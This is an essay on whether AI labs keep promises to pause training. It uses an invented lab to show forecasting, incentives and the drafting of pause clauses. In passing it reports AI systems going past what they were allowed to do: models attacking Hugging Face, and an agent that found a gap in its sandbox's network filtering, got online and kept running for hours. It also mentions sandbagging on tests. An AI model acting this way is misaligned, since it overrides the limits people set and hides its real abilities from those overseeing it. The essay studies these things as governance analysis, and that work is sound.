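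The danger was also easy to see, because OpenAI's staff had just watched their own models attack another company. Pilots who abandoned an unstable approach had likewise rated the risk much higher than those who landed. But a model can cross a capability threshold without harming anyone, which leaves staff with only a test score as evidence for pausing. If the safeguards then needed a year of work and a competitor was about to release a better model, the leaders who paused for two weeks in July might decide differently.

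## Estimating the chance that a lab will pause

No lab has yet faced a year-long pause while its rivals carried on, so anyone asking whether one would stop has to make a forecast. A forecaster can start with how often AI companies have kept other promises, then estimate the chance of each event needed to get from a dangerous model to a pause, and finally work out whether stopping would look worthwhile to the lab when the trigger arrives.

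Tern is an invented lab whose safety framework requires it to stop training any model that could help people make biological weapons until it can protect the weights from theft. Tern needs about six more months to finish that protection, and two rivals are close behind. If it builds such a model, how likely is it to stop for those six months? The chance that it will pause at all is lower, because it may never build one. All the numbers about Tern are illustrative, and a reader judging a real lab would need to replace them all.

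### The outside view

Most people forecast by studying the case in front of them and imagining how it will go, which psychologists call the inside view. A forecaster taking the outside view starts with how often similar cases turned out well, and considers the details of this case afterward. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used this distinction to explain why planners often expect to finish sooner than similar projects did.

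Planners neglect the outside view partly because they know so much about their own case. Tern's leaders know their budget, their security plan and how seriously their colleagues take the danger, and figures about other companies seem crude by comparison. Plans also describe how things will go right and rarely list the many ways they could go wrong. If somebody mentions another company's broken promise, the leaders can easily find some way in which that company was different. An employee who puts the chance of a pause at one in three may also seem to be accusing the boss of insincerity.

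The neglect can make predictions much less accurate. The students in Dunning's study would have predicted their own daffodil buying far better if they had used their forecast for their peers.

The hard part is choosing what to compare Tern with. The closest match is AI companies' record on their other safety pledges, although most of those required much less than a pause.

### AI companies' record on other pledges

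The most systematic count of kept promises comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored 16 companies on eight promises first made in 2023, including testing models for dangers and protecting model weights. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no items and awarded a point only if the company's own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the requirement.

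The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed about a year after most of the others. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. The starting estimate for a frontier lab should therefore be higher than for the average signatory.

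A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise, because the company may have acted without publishing anything. Some points were also too easy to earn. Fourteen companies received full marks for watermarking, many because they made no audio or image models to watermark. A lab that never reached the trigger for its pause commitment would get credit just as easily.

Companies did best on promises that were in their interest anyway. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. The average score for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but the individual scores it reports average 17.) Some of those zeros may be unfair, since companies have good reasons to keep their security measures secret. But weight security is expensive, and it is the safeguard Tern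 hasn't finished.

The promise at Seoul to publish a safety framework had a deadline, which makes it easier to check. In February 2025, when the frameworks were due, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the 16 original signatories had not fully kept their promise. Four more companies signed later. By November, eight of the 20 had still not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

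Publishing a framework is much easier than following it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often can't tell whether a company is following its framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented, but bases this on Anthropic's own answer to a survey.

Several disputes concern safety reports that came late or not at all. The Seoul signatories also promised to report their models' abilities and risks publicly. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a safety report. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, a Google manager said in early April that the company considered the release experimental. A six-page report followed about three weeks after the release. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan,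 2025) reports that 60 British lawmakers accused Google in August of breaking its word, and that Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. According to the same article, OpenAI chose not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model".

In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking a California law that requires large developers to follow their own published policies. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had promised in its Frontier Governance Framework to give each new model a risk tier in four areas. The Midas Project found no tiers for three models released since then. OpenAI had rated the models under its Preparedness Framework instead, and said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

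No company admitted to breaking a promise in these disputes. Google called its model experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 fell outside the promise. Tern could do something similar by finding that its model falls just short of the threshold, so a forecaster should worry about that at least as much as about Tern openly breaking its promise.

How companies respond to risks found by outside testers is also relevant. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 179 findings of significant risk in frontier models. For 154 of them, or 86 percent, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it, so the actual response rate is probably higher than 14 percent.

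These figures measure different things, so averaging them would make no sense, but they give a rough sense of scale. The leading companies could show that they had kept about three-quarters of their promises in a set that mostly required little sacrifice. Nine months after the deadline, 60 percent of the Seoul signatories had published a framework. Companies publicly answered about one serious finding in seven. A six-month pause would be a much greater sacrifice than any of these, so 20 to 50 percent seems a reasonable illustrative starting range for Tern.

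### From a dangerous model to a pause

Tern's rule will produce a pause only if Tern detects the danger, declares that the model has met the trigger, still has the rule in force, and obeys it. One way to estimate the chance of a pause is to imagine 100 futures in which Tern builds the dangerous model and count how many remain after each condition is applied.

| What has to happen | Illustrative chance, given the events above it | Futures left out of 100 |
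|---|---|---|
| Tern detects the danger | 0.8 | 80 |
| Tern declares that the trigger has been met | 0.7 | 56 |
| The rule is still in force | 0.6 | 34 |
| Tern obeys the rule | 0.8 | 27 |

The chance of a pause is the product of the four figures:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.27.

Each event is more likely than not, but the chance that Tern pauses is only about 0.27. A loyal employee might give each of the four events a probability of 0.95, which would make the chance of a pause 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. None of the employee's four figures looks absurd by itself. But 0.81 is well above the starting range, and it would mean that Tern is more likely to keep its hardest promise than leading companies were to show that they had kept much easier ones. The employee and a skeptic who estimates 0.27 would learn more by comparing their figures for each event and looking for the largest gap than by arguing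 about their final estimates.

For Tern, the least certain link is whether the rule survives. The Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the institute's reviewers are also prominent advocates. Still, anyone can check the main changes by comparing old and new versions of the labs' frameworks. A rule can also survive but no longer require much, as when a lab adds an escape clause. A forecaster should count that as a partial failure.

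If Tern made its rule much harder to change, and so raised the chance that the rule stays in place from 0.6 to 0.9, the chance of a pause would rise to about 0.40. Raising the chance that Tern obeys the rule from 0.8 to 0.9 would bring it only to 0.30. Improving the least likely step usually helps most, provided that this doesn't make another step less likely. For example, a rule that nobody can change might make Tern's staff more reluctant to declare that a model has met the trigger.

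Each figure is conditional on the events before it. The 0.8 for obedience applies only to the 34 futures in which Tern has found the danger, admitted it and left the rule alone. A lab that has done all this probably means to stop. Tern's willingness to stop might be only 0.5 across all 100 futures, but using that figure in the last row would give 0.17, which is too low because it counts the same reluctance twice. The earlier rows already exclude many futures in which a reluctant Tern explains away a test result or rewrites the rule.

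The chain also leaves out pauses that happen for other reasons. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra although no written threshold required it, and Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks after it had dropped its promise. If Tern would still pause in a tenth of the 73 futures where the chain breaks, that adds about 7 pauses, for a total of 34 in 100. To judge whether the promise matters, a forecaster would also have to estimate how often Tern would pause if it had never made one.

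### Whether stopping pays at the trigger

An estimate of the chance that Tern will keep its promise to pause should take into account Tern's incentives as well as its character. Tern's leaders will compare what they gain by stopping with what they lose, and a forecaster can try to make the same comparison in advance.

Let *a* be the chance that Tern's model causes a catastrophe, and *H* the harm if it does, so that *aH* is the expected harm from the model. Rivals may build something just as dangerous, in which case some of the harm would happen whether or not Tern stopped. Call that share *s*. By stopping, Tern prevents only the rest, (1 − *s*)*aH*. It also avoids *P*, the cost of breaking its promise, which includes embarrassment, resignations and perhaps legal trouble. Against this it must set *C*, the cost of stopping. Stopping pays if

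(1 − *s*)*aH* + *P* ≥ *C*.

All of these quantities are as Tern's leaders see them, in the same made-up unit. Suppose *aH* is 20, *P* is 2 and *C* is 10. If the leaders think rivals would cause 80 percent of the harm anyway, stopping is worth 0.2 × 20 + 2 = 6, which is less than 10, so they continue. If they think rivals would cause only 20 percent of it, stopping is worth 0.8 × 20 + 2 = 18, so they stop. The danger from Tern's model is the same in both cases. The decision changes at *s* = 0.6, where stopping is worth exactly 10.

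This gives leaders who want to continue an easy way to justify it. Suppose a disinterested analyst would put *s* at 0.5, which makes stopping worth 12. If Tern's leaders put it at 0.7, stopping is worth only 8, and they can continue without feeling guilty. They only have to be somewhat more pessimistic than the analyst about two competitors whose unreleased models they have never seen, and they can do this without denying that their own model is dangerous or admitting that they care about revenue. Nobody can easily prove them wrong, because *s* depends on what would have happened if Tern had stopped.

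The estimate can also be self-fulfilling. If Tern and its two rivals each put *s* at 0.8 because of the other two, all three continue, and each company's decision seems to confirm what the others believed. Yet if all three stopped, they would prevent most of the harm. In the first half of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind each expressed support for the option of a slowdown or pause, but only if companies in several countries stopped together on terms that others could verify. None offered to stop first and, in terms of the condition above, they wanted a lower *s* before they would accept *C*.

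The other quantities matter too. If nearly all the harm fell on outsiders and Tern's leaders gave that harm only half weight, *aH* would drop from 20 to about 10. Stopping would then be worth about 10 even with *s* at 0.2, barely enough to justify it. If a longer pause raised *C* to 20, the cost would exceed the 18 that stopping was worth in the favourable case. With *s* at 0.8, *P* would have to triple, from 2 to 6, to make stopping worthwhile.

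If a forecaster thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Tern's leaders will put *s* below 0.6, given that they have already declared the danger and kept the rule, that is a reason to use 0.8 for obedience in the chain. But the leaders can make the same calculation, and if they see months ahead that stopping won't be worthwhile, they have a reason to change the rule before the model is ready, when doing so will probably attract less criticism. A forecaster who learns that a strong rival has appeared should therefore lower the estimated chance that the rule survives, as well as the chance that it is obeyed.

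### Signs that should change the estimate

| Sign | What it affects | Chance of a pause |
|---|---|---|
| The lab tests at fixed points in training and lets outsiders run their own tests | Detection | Up |
| The lab publishes specific responses to outsiders' findings | Declaration | Up |
| Staff describe thresholds as ambiguous or too strict | Declaration, and whether the rule survives | Down |
| The lab weakens its framework shortly before a major model | Whether the rule survives | Down |
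| The lab has cash reserves, and customer contracts that allow for delays | *C* falls | Up |
| Investors or customers expect a model by a fixed date | *C* rises | Down |
| Close rivals face the same limit and outsiders can check them | *s* falls | Up |
| Leaders often say that others will build it anyway | Their estimate of *s* rises | Down |

A sign is useful only if it is more common among labs that would pause than among labs that wouldn't. Almost every lab says it takes safety seriously, so another such statement should not change the estimate. Suppose labs that would pause are twice as likely as other labs to hold a large cash reserve for delays. If Tern turns out to have such a reserve, the odds of a pause double from 34:66 to 68:66, and the chance rises from 34 percent to about 51 percent.

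Auditing will soon test whether labs keep their promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that auditing was rare in the published frameworks it examined. Google DeepMind and xAI each scored 10 percent on internal audit, and Anthropic scored 25 percent. In December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to aim to have a board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish.

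A company's agreement to hire an auditor by a set date should barely change anyone's estimate of the chance that it will pause, since signing was easy. Hiring an auditor is a small step compared with halting a training run, so missing the date would be a bad sign and meeting it would be only a weak good sign. It would be a much better sign if the company delayed a model because an auditor published a serious criticism.

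It helps to decide in advance how far each sign would move the estimate. Otherwise someone who likes the lab will tend to give weight to good news and excuse bad news, and the lab's leaders may make the same mistake about *s*.

### Errors in the method

The estimate's largest weakness is the lack of cases. Suppose three labs had met their triggers with safeguards unfinished, and one of them had paused. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1 to 91 percent. The real record has only one clear case, OpenAI's partial slowdown over Astra. With so little data, 0.27 is not meaningfully different from 0.30, and it would not be very surprising if a lab did better than the estimate.

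The links are also correlated, because the same leaders influence most of them. Suppose there is an even chance that Tern's leaders are firmly committed to pausing, in which case declaration, survival of the rule and obedience each have a chance of 0.9. Otherwise each has a chance of 0.4. The average for each link is 0.65, and a forecaster who multiplied those averages, along with 0.8 for detection, would get

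0.8 × 0.65³ ≈ 0.22.

The correct calculation treats the two kinds of leaders separately and then averages the results:

0.8 × (0.9³ + 0.4³) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.32.

Multiplying the probabilities of the links as if they were independent gives too low an estimate. Once Tern has declared the danger, its leaders are more likely to be committed to pausing, so the later links should get higher probabilities. But correlation can also make an insider's estimate too high. The employee who put 0.95 on every link may have done so for a single reason, such as trust in the chief executive, and if that trust is misplaced, every figure is inflated.

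Dividing an event into more steps tends to bias the estimate downward, because few people are willing to give any step a probability as high as 0.99. A forecaster who puts 0.8 on "Tern obeys the rule" could split it into a recommendation, a decision by the chief executive and a vote by the board, put 0.8 on each, and end up with 0.51 without having learned anything about Tern. Estimating the probability of the whole event before dividing it is a useful check. If the two estimates differ widely, one of them leaves something out.

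Finally, some labs may have delayed training runs without telling anyone, which would make their public record look worse than their conduct. But a lab is even less likely to announce that it met a trigger for pausing and carried on. The known pauses therefore don't show how often labs keep their promise, and an estimate based on them could be too high or too low.

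## Writing terms that hold when the trigger is reached

On the illustrative figures for Tern, its rule leads to a pause in about 27 of 100 futures in which it builds a dangerous model. Whoever drafts the rule can improve those odds, but only before the test results arrive. A first draft might read:

> Tern will stop training any model that could help people make biological weapons until adequate security is in place, unless leadership considers the overall risk acceptable in light of other developers' conduct. Tern may update this policy as the field develops.

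Although the words "will stop" sound firm, the promise lets Tern's leaders decide which models count, how much security is adequate and how badly a rival must behave. They would make these decisions with a finished model in front of them. The drafter's job is to settle these matters now, and settling most of them requires giving something up.

### A trigger below the danger

Tern needs six months to protect its weights from theft. If its trigger gives four months' warning before a model becomes dangerous, and security work starts at once, Tern will have to stop for about two months. With six months' warning, it may not have to stop at all. An earlier trigger therefore shortens the pause, which makes leaders more likely to go through with it.

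Tests also tend to understate what a model can do. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to draw them out. A model may do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework suggests either finding a test method that overcomes sandbagging or assuming a cautious upper estimate of the model's abilities.

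But a low trigger also goes off for harmless models, and staff may come to ignore it, as pilots do with unstable approaches. Using more than one test helps. Suppose Tern has three tests with independent errors, and each test misses 30 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones.

| Tern pauses if | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A single test raises an alarm | 30% | 10% |
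| Any of the three does | 3% | 27% |
| At least two of the three do | 22% | 3% |

Tern can combine the last two rules. One alarm could start further testing and faster security work, and two could stop the training. Real tests are less independent than this, since a sandbagging model might fool all three, so it helps to have one indicator that doesn't depend on the model's answers, such as the computing power used in training.

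The draft also has to cover inconclusive results. Tern could proceed with added safeguards, as Anthropic did in May 2025. That works when the safeguards are ready, but Tern needs six months to build the one it lacks. Or Tern could pause by default, which gives its staff a reason to produce clear results. Under OpenAI's similar rule for security alerts, staff must stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

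The objection to pausing by default is that doubt about a model's danger may last. Anthropic still had no clear answer about biological weapons after more than nine months. A reasonable compromise is to let training continue for 30 days under closer monitoring while staff investigate, and to stop it if they still can't rule out the danger. The pause would then end once the safeguards were finished, even if the model's danger was still uncertain.

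### Who declares and who decides

In July 2026, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) reported a suspicion, based on the models that attacked Hugging Face, that OpenAI had already passed its own Critical threshold. OpenAI's framework gave outside experts no way to get a ruling on this. In early August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company says Astra had no part in the attack. A drafter can address such disputes by specifying who may ask for a ruling, such as any employee or outside tester, and how soon the lab must answer.

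The people who run the tests need some protection too. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whoever is right, a reorganisation could leave a lab with nobody responsible for testing whether the trigger has been reached. Tern can guard against that by treating a late test as a positive one.

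A lab can give the decision to stop to a named officer, such as the head of safety, who understands the evidence and can act within hours. But the chief executive can overrule or replace that officer, and an officer who halts an expensive training run over a false alarm may lose the job. A board has more authority and can approve the spending that a long pause requires, but it meets rarely, depends on executives for information, and answers to investors who want the model released.

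Like the board that monitored the hormone trial, a panel of outsiders has no product to protect. It will know less about the model than the staff do, and it may be too cautious because it loses nothing if work stops. Its members can also acquire a stake, for example by hoping to work at Tern the following year. The protocols for OpenAI's embedded assessors cover conflict disclosures, cool-off periods and disputes with the company, and Tern's panel would need terms on all of these.

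Tern could let the officer start a halt alone but allow only the panel to end it. If the officer halts work by mistake, Tern loses a few days. A mistaken restart could be much worse, so restarting should need the agreement of people who gain nothing from it.

### What stops, and how fast

Fortune read OpenAI's phrase "halt further development" as a commitment to pause model development, but OpenAI let some work on Astra continue. The phrase allows either reading, so a drafter should list what has to stop.

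The stops can come in grades. The smallest would end one training run, the next would stop the training and internal use of every model at least as capable as the one in that run, and the largest would stop all frontier training. Leaders will order a small stop more readily than a large one. A small stop also spares work that poses no danger, as when OpenAI reviewed its research jobs individually after the July incident to see which could safely resume. But leaders may never go beyond the smallest grade, so Tern could have the next grade begin automatically if nobody has explained the alarm after a set number of days.

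Some work should continue during a halt, because the safeguards can't be finished without it. When OpenAI moved work to its newly secured environments, it gave priority to safety and alignment. But many techniques that make a model safer also make it more capable, and a lab could call almost any work safety research. A narrower permission would let staff test the model and build the missing safeguards, but not train it further.

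A clause also needs a maximum time to halt. On September 20, an OpenAI agent found a gap in its sandbox's network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued for roughly two and a half hours until employees shut it down themselves.

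In *Control Room*, OpenAI has since described a central system for stopping research jobs. The system has a limit of 35 seconds between a decision to intervene and the end of the model's output, and it also stops output if it breaks down itself. But the limit doesn't cover the period before the decision, when a reluctant lab is most likely to lose time. A time limit in a pause commitment should therefore run from the alert or the test result.

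### Evidence for restarting

Under the first draft, Tern may resume when security is "adequate". The drafter could instead set the test for adequacy in advance. Under OpenAI's framework, staff do this by choosing a way to measure each safeguard and a level it must reach. Nobody knows now which protections will matter in two years, so a requirement that describes a result will probably last longer than one that names a technique. For example, Tern could require that a team of hired attackers fail to copy the weights after a month of trying.

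A pause commitment may also need separate terms for ending the pause on the suspect model and on the lab's other work. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that during the September halt, OpenAI planned to resume its other work but gave up on the model that had got online, and would instead start a new run with further alignment work. A lab that can restart most of its work has less reason to argue that a suspect model is safe.

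Labs also have to choose who bears the burden of proof. Thiokol's engineers believed NASA had expected them to prove that launching Challenger was unsafe. OpenAI wrote in September that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, although it still regards full safety cases as an aspiration. Such a requirement puts the burden on whoever wants to continue, so the pause goes on if evidence is missing.

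The pause could then last indefinitely, which is a drawback. A fixed term of, say, 90 days would limit the delay, and leaders might be readier to keep such a promise. But it would end whether or not the danger had passed, and a lab could wait it out. Tern could leave the pause open-ended and have the panel publish, every 90 days, a list of what is still missing, so that investors and staff would at least know what they were waiting for.

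### When a rival goes ahead

The simplest option is for Tern to write its rule without an escape clause. Its leaders would then have no excuse to use, but under enough pressure they might scrap the whole rule. A generous clause doesn't prevent that either. Anthropic had one from October 2024 and still removed its promise sixteen months later.

If Tern does want an exit, it should count a rival's conduct only when that conduct affects the particular safeguard Tern would relax. Tern shouldn't relax its security rule just because a rival sells access to an equally dangerous model with hardly any protection against misuse. Thieves might gain little from Tern's weights while they can use the rival's service, but the rival can close that service next month, and nobody can recall stolen weights. The case for relaxing the rule is much stronger if the rival has published its weights, because anyone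 can keep a copy for good. So for the security rule, only a model that people can download should count. Forecasts and rumours about what a competitor is training shouldn't count at all.

The panel should check the claim. Whether stopping is worthwhile depends on *s*, the share of the harm that rivals would cause anyway, and Tern's leaders are tempted to overestimate it. An outside verifier would in effect estimate *s* for them.

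Tern should still have obligations after the exception takes effect. OpenAI's clause requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival, which is a low standard if the rival is reckless. A minimum that Tern sets in advance doesn't fall when a competitor's standards do. The exception should also expire unless the panel renews it, since the rival may later withdraw a service or improve its protections.

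### Changing the text

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was revising its framework after Astra had neared the Critical threshold. OpenAI made its interim rules stricter, but the people who did so could have loosened the threshold instead. OpenAI writes in its separate Frontier Governance Framework that it will update the text as its "processes and regulatory requirements change", a reason broad enough to cover almost any revision.

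A drafter can make a rule easier to tighten than to weaken. Tern could tighten its rule at any time, but would have to give 90 days' public notice, with reasons, before weakening it. A weaker version would not apply to a model already in training or under review. Under such a rule, Anthropic could not have narrowed its security standard less than three weeks before it first switched on the relevant safeguards.

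The drawback is that Tern must wait three months to correct its mistakes. If a test flags every model that can pass a school biology exam, the lab shouldn't have to pause because of it. The panel could approve a correction sooner, provided it publishes the reason. The notice period must also apply to changes to the notice period itself, or Tern could delete it first and weaken everything else the next day.

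### Money, customers and staff

Good wording won't help a lab that can't afford to stop. Suppose Tern takes in $200 million a month and spends $300 million. Over six months, it would normally need $600 million from investors. If a pause lowers its average revenue to $150 million a month, it needs $900 million. Tern has to secure the extra $300 million before the trigger is reached, because investors will offer poor terms to a lab that has just stopped its main project. Tern's leaders may object that the same money could pay for security engineers now. They would be partly right, since faster security work also shortens the pause.

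Tern needs similar plans for its customers and computing. It can avoid contracts that promise a new model by a given date. It can also decide in advance how to use its chips during a halt, such as for serving existing models or testing safeguards. Without a plan, idle chips will give it a reason to restart.

Staff may be harder to plan for. A forum post, *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, argues that the researchers who make models more capable would lose the most in a pause. They have high status and knowledge that competitors would pay for. If many of them left for a lab that hadn't paused, the dangerous work would continue there and the careful lab would fall behind. Leaders who expected this would avoid pausing. The author thinks a sudden halt could set off a staff revolt as large as the one at OpenAI when the board fired Altman.

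The proposed remedies are to warn staff early, keep an up-to-date plan for moving them to other work, and offer paid leave, possibly for years. An internal betting market on the chance of a pause could help provide the warning. Commenters also suggested giving each employee a "pause role", a project to join if training stopped. One thought this would be easier than it sounds, because software companies reorganise often and the people who keep servers running hardly care what the servers are for. Another doubted that detailed plans would remain useful, since the work needed depends on what caused the pause.

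The most useful comment was about pay. An engineer with a salary of $300,000 and $900,000 in shares loses the equivalent of a year's salary if a pause cuts the share price by a third. The commenter recommended paying staff mainly in cash, which keeps its value if the lab stops, and another commenter suggested buying back staff's existing shares. Both remedies use cash the lab would need during a pause. Shares that staff receive only if they stay also discourage them from leaving. Tern might do better to keep the shares and promise a cash payment to those who stay through a halt.

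An Anthropic employee replied that the company's 2023 policy already promised to manage plans and finances for a pause, and that staff had discussed what they would do. The employee expected a pause to be stressful, but "for reasons upstream of the conditional pause". That seems right if the pause follows an alarming discovery. It is less reassuring if the pause follows an ambiguous test score, when many researchers may see no emergency. Anthropic also replaced the financial promise a year later, so outsiders can't tell whether the plan is still in place.

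The post is an argument without data, and its author admits to knowing almost nothing about how labs work inside. OpenAI's experience in 2026 may even be evidence against it, since one observer thought more researchers would have left if the company had not paused. A short pause after a visible accident may keep worried staff, while a long one after a disputed test may drive away ambitious ones. A lab could ask its employees anonymously what they would do in each case.

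### Rehearsing a halt

OpenAI expected its training run to stop automatically on September 20. A surprise drill might have exposed the fault in the automatic stop before it was needed. On September 18, California's governor had signed an order directing officials to advance a shutdown switch for frontier models and to check regularly that it works. Experts quoted in Stan's article doubt that a switch is enough, because large models run across many data centres that their developer may not control. A useful drill therefore has to include the companies that own the machines.

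Leaders need to practise pausing, just as engineers do. Shortly before a launch, Tern could give its board an invented but realistic test result, along with the real sales forecasts, and ask for a decision that afternoon. Directors would find out which contracts penalise a delay and who has the authority to call the cloud provider. Tern could then stop one valuable run for three days without warning. It would lose some computing time, but it would learn what stopping actually costs instead of guessing.

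A drill is a limited test of will. Three days without training is very different from six months with a rival taking customers, and experience of one kind of pressure seems to help little with another. A successful drill might even make leaders overconfident, like the smokers who held a cigarette because they believed a sham test result that said they had strong self-control. A drill is useful for measuring costs and finding broken switches, but the board's feeling that it coped well is not evidence about a real pause.

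### The clause rewritten

With these choices made, Tern's two sentences become six numbered terms. The annexes would contain the detailed tests and security standards.

> Each time a model's training compute doubles, and at least every 60 days, Tern will run two tests of whether the model can help with biological weapons, and an outside laboratory will run a third. Tern will set the alarm scores before training begins. The trigger is reached if two tests reach their alarm scores, if one does and the review panel cannot rule out the danger within 30 days, or if any test is 14 days late. Within 24 hours of the trigger, the head of safety will stop the training and internal use of that model and of every model at least as capable. Staff may continue only to test these models and build the missing safeguards. Work may resume when the panel, whose members have no financial interest in Tern, confirms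 that the safeguards in Annex A have passed the tests listed there. If the panel confirms that anyone can download an equally dangerous model, it may accept the lower security standard in Annex B for 90 days at a time. Tern may strengthen these terms at any time. It may weaken them only after 90 days' public notice with reasons, and no weaker term will apply to a model already in training.

| First draft | Rewrite | What Tern can no longer do |
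|---|---|---|
| "could help people make biological weapons" | Alarm scores, a time limit for doubtful results, and a penalty for late tests | Put off a test or wait for a clearer result |
| "stop training" | Stop training and internal use within 24 hours, for equally capable models too | Keep using the model, or move the work to a similar one |
| "adequate security" | Safeguards that have passed tests listed in advance | Lower the standard after seeing the bill |
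| "leadership considers the overall risk acceptable" | Outside panel decides on restarts and exceptions | Judge its own case |
| "other developers' conduct" | An equally dangerous model that anyone can download | Cite a rumour about a rival |
| "may update this policy" | 90 days' notice, and no weakening for models in training | Change the rule after a bad result |

The rewrite still has gaps. Tern could abandon a model, give notice, and train a similar one under weaker terms three months later. It also chooses the panel, although the rule on financial interests narrows the choice. The panel has only the authority Tern gives it, unless a law or a contract adds more.

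Suppose the new terms raise the chance of detection from 0.8 to 0.9, of declaration from 0.7 to 0.85, and of the rule's survival from 0.6 to 0.75, and leave obedience at 0.8. The chance of a pause rises from 0.27 to

0.9 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.8 ≈ 0.46.

But if the terms are so strict that leaders are more inclined to scrap them, and survival falls to 0.4, the result is about 0.24, slightly worse than the first draft. A drafter who can't get all six terms accepted should probably start with the amendment rule and the treatment of doubtful results. These two terms address what happened at Anthropic, where the evidence stayed unclear and the company then withdrew the promise.

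### Triggers that discourage measurement

A strict trigger gives a lab a reason not to test whether the trigger has been reached. Suppose Tern would lose 10 units of value from a pause, and an honest test has a 30 percent chance of leading to one. Tern then loses an expected 3 units by running the test and nothing by skipping it. Karnofsky described a milder form of this pressure at Anthropic.

Treating a late test as a positive one reverses the incentive. Skipping the test now brings a certain loss of 10, so Tern is better off testing. But Tern still gains from an easy test, because one that catches only a third of the results an honest test would catch has an expected loss of 1. An outside laboratory should therefore run at least one of the three tests, and Tern should set the alarm scores before anyone has seen a result. Keeping the first step small also helps, because an employee will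 report a single alarm more readily if it leads to a month of extra testing than if it shuts down the lab's main project.

A lab could still avoid measurement in subtler ways, such as by not funding research into better tests. Regular outside review of the tests would help, but reviewers would find it harder to notice a missing test than to criticise a bad one.

The other serious objection is that a rigid rule can force a stop that does harm. For example, criminals might be attacking hospitals through unknown software flaws when Tern's halted model is the best available tool for finding those flaws. The panel could have the power to approve a specific use for a limited time inside a sealed environment. Leaders should not have that power, because almost any model has some valuable use that they could cite to justify an exception.

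A harder objection to answer is that stopping is itself harmful because a careful lab loses its lead. One commenter on the forum post argued that a lab loses its lead if it pays its researchers to stay idle, since new people will enter the field and learn the same skills. If that is right, a unilateral pause of a year may add little safety, however well its terms are written. A pause of a few weeks or months loses less of the lead, and an early trigger is the best way to keep it that short.

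### Goals and risk reports instead of a promise

A lab can avoid these difficulties by not promising to pause. Since February 2026, Anthropic has relied mainly on public goals that it grades itself on and regular reports that explain why it thinks its risks are justified. Its staff have less reason to understate a danger when admitting it doesn't automatically halt work. The company can also change its safeguards as it learns, and the reports give readers more information than a statement that a model fell below some threshold.

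The drawback is that reporting a high risk doesn't commit a company to any particular action. The company can defend the risk and carry on. It also writes the report itself, while it has a model to sell. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic argued in August that it need not pause as long as its safeguards held. In making that argument, Anthropic did not promise to stop if one of them failed.

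A drafter could have the report list the assumptions behind its conclusion, for instance that a model in training cannot reach the internet, and add a promise that the lab will stop the affected work within a set time if any of them proves false. OpenAI did much the same in September, without a written rule requiring it. Staff can usually tell that a model has reached the internet far sooner than they can agree on whether it would help someone build a weapon, so this kind of trigger is harder to dispute. The promise wouldn't cover a model that is dangerous in a way nobody listed. For dangers that a lab can describe in advance but not yet protect against, such as Tern's, reports alone leave the decision to the same leaders under the same pressure, as the first draft did.

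## Enforcement from outside the lab

Tern's review panel can refuse to let work restart, but Tern appointed the panel and could dismiss it. A lab can't dismiss regulators, shareholders or rivals, and it can't easily replace its research staff. Each of these groups can hurt a lab that breaks a promise, but in December 2026 none of them could reliably make a lab keep a promise to stop training.

### California and New York

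Since January 2026, California's *SB 53* (2025) has required large AI developers to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The law defines large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds, protections and outside testing. Pausing isn't one of them, so a lab can satisfy the law without promising to pause.

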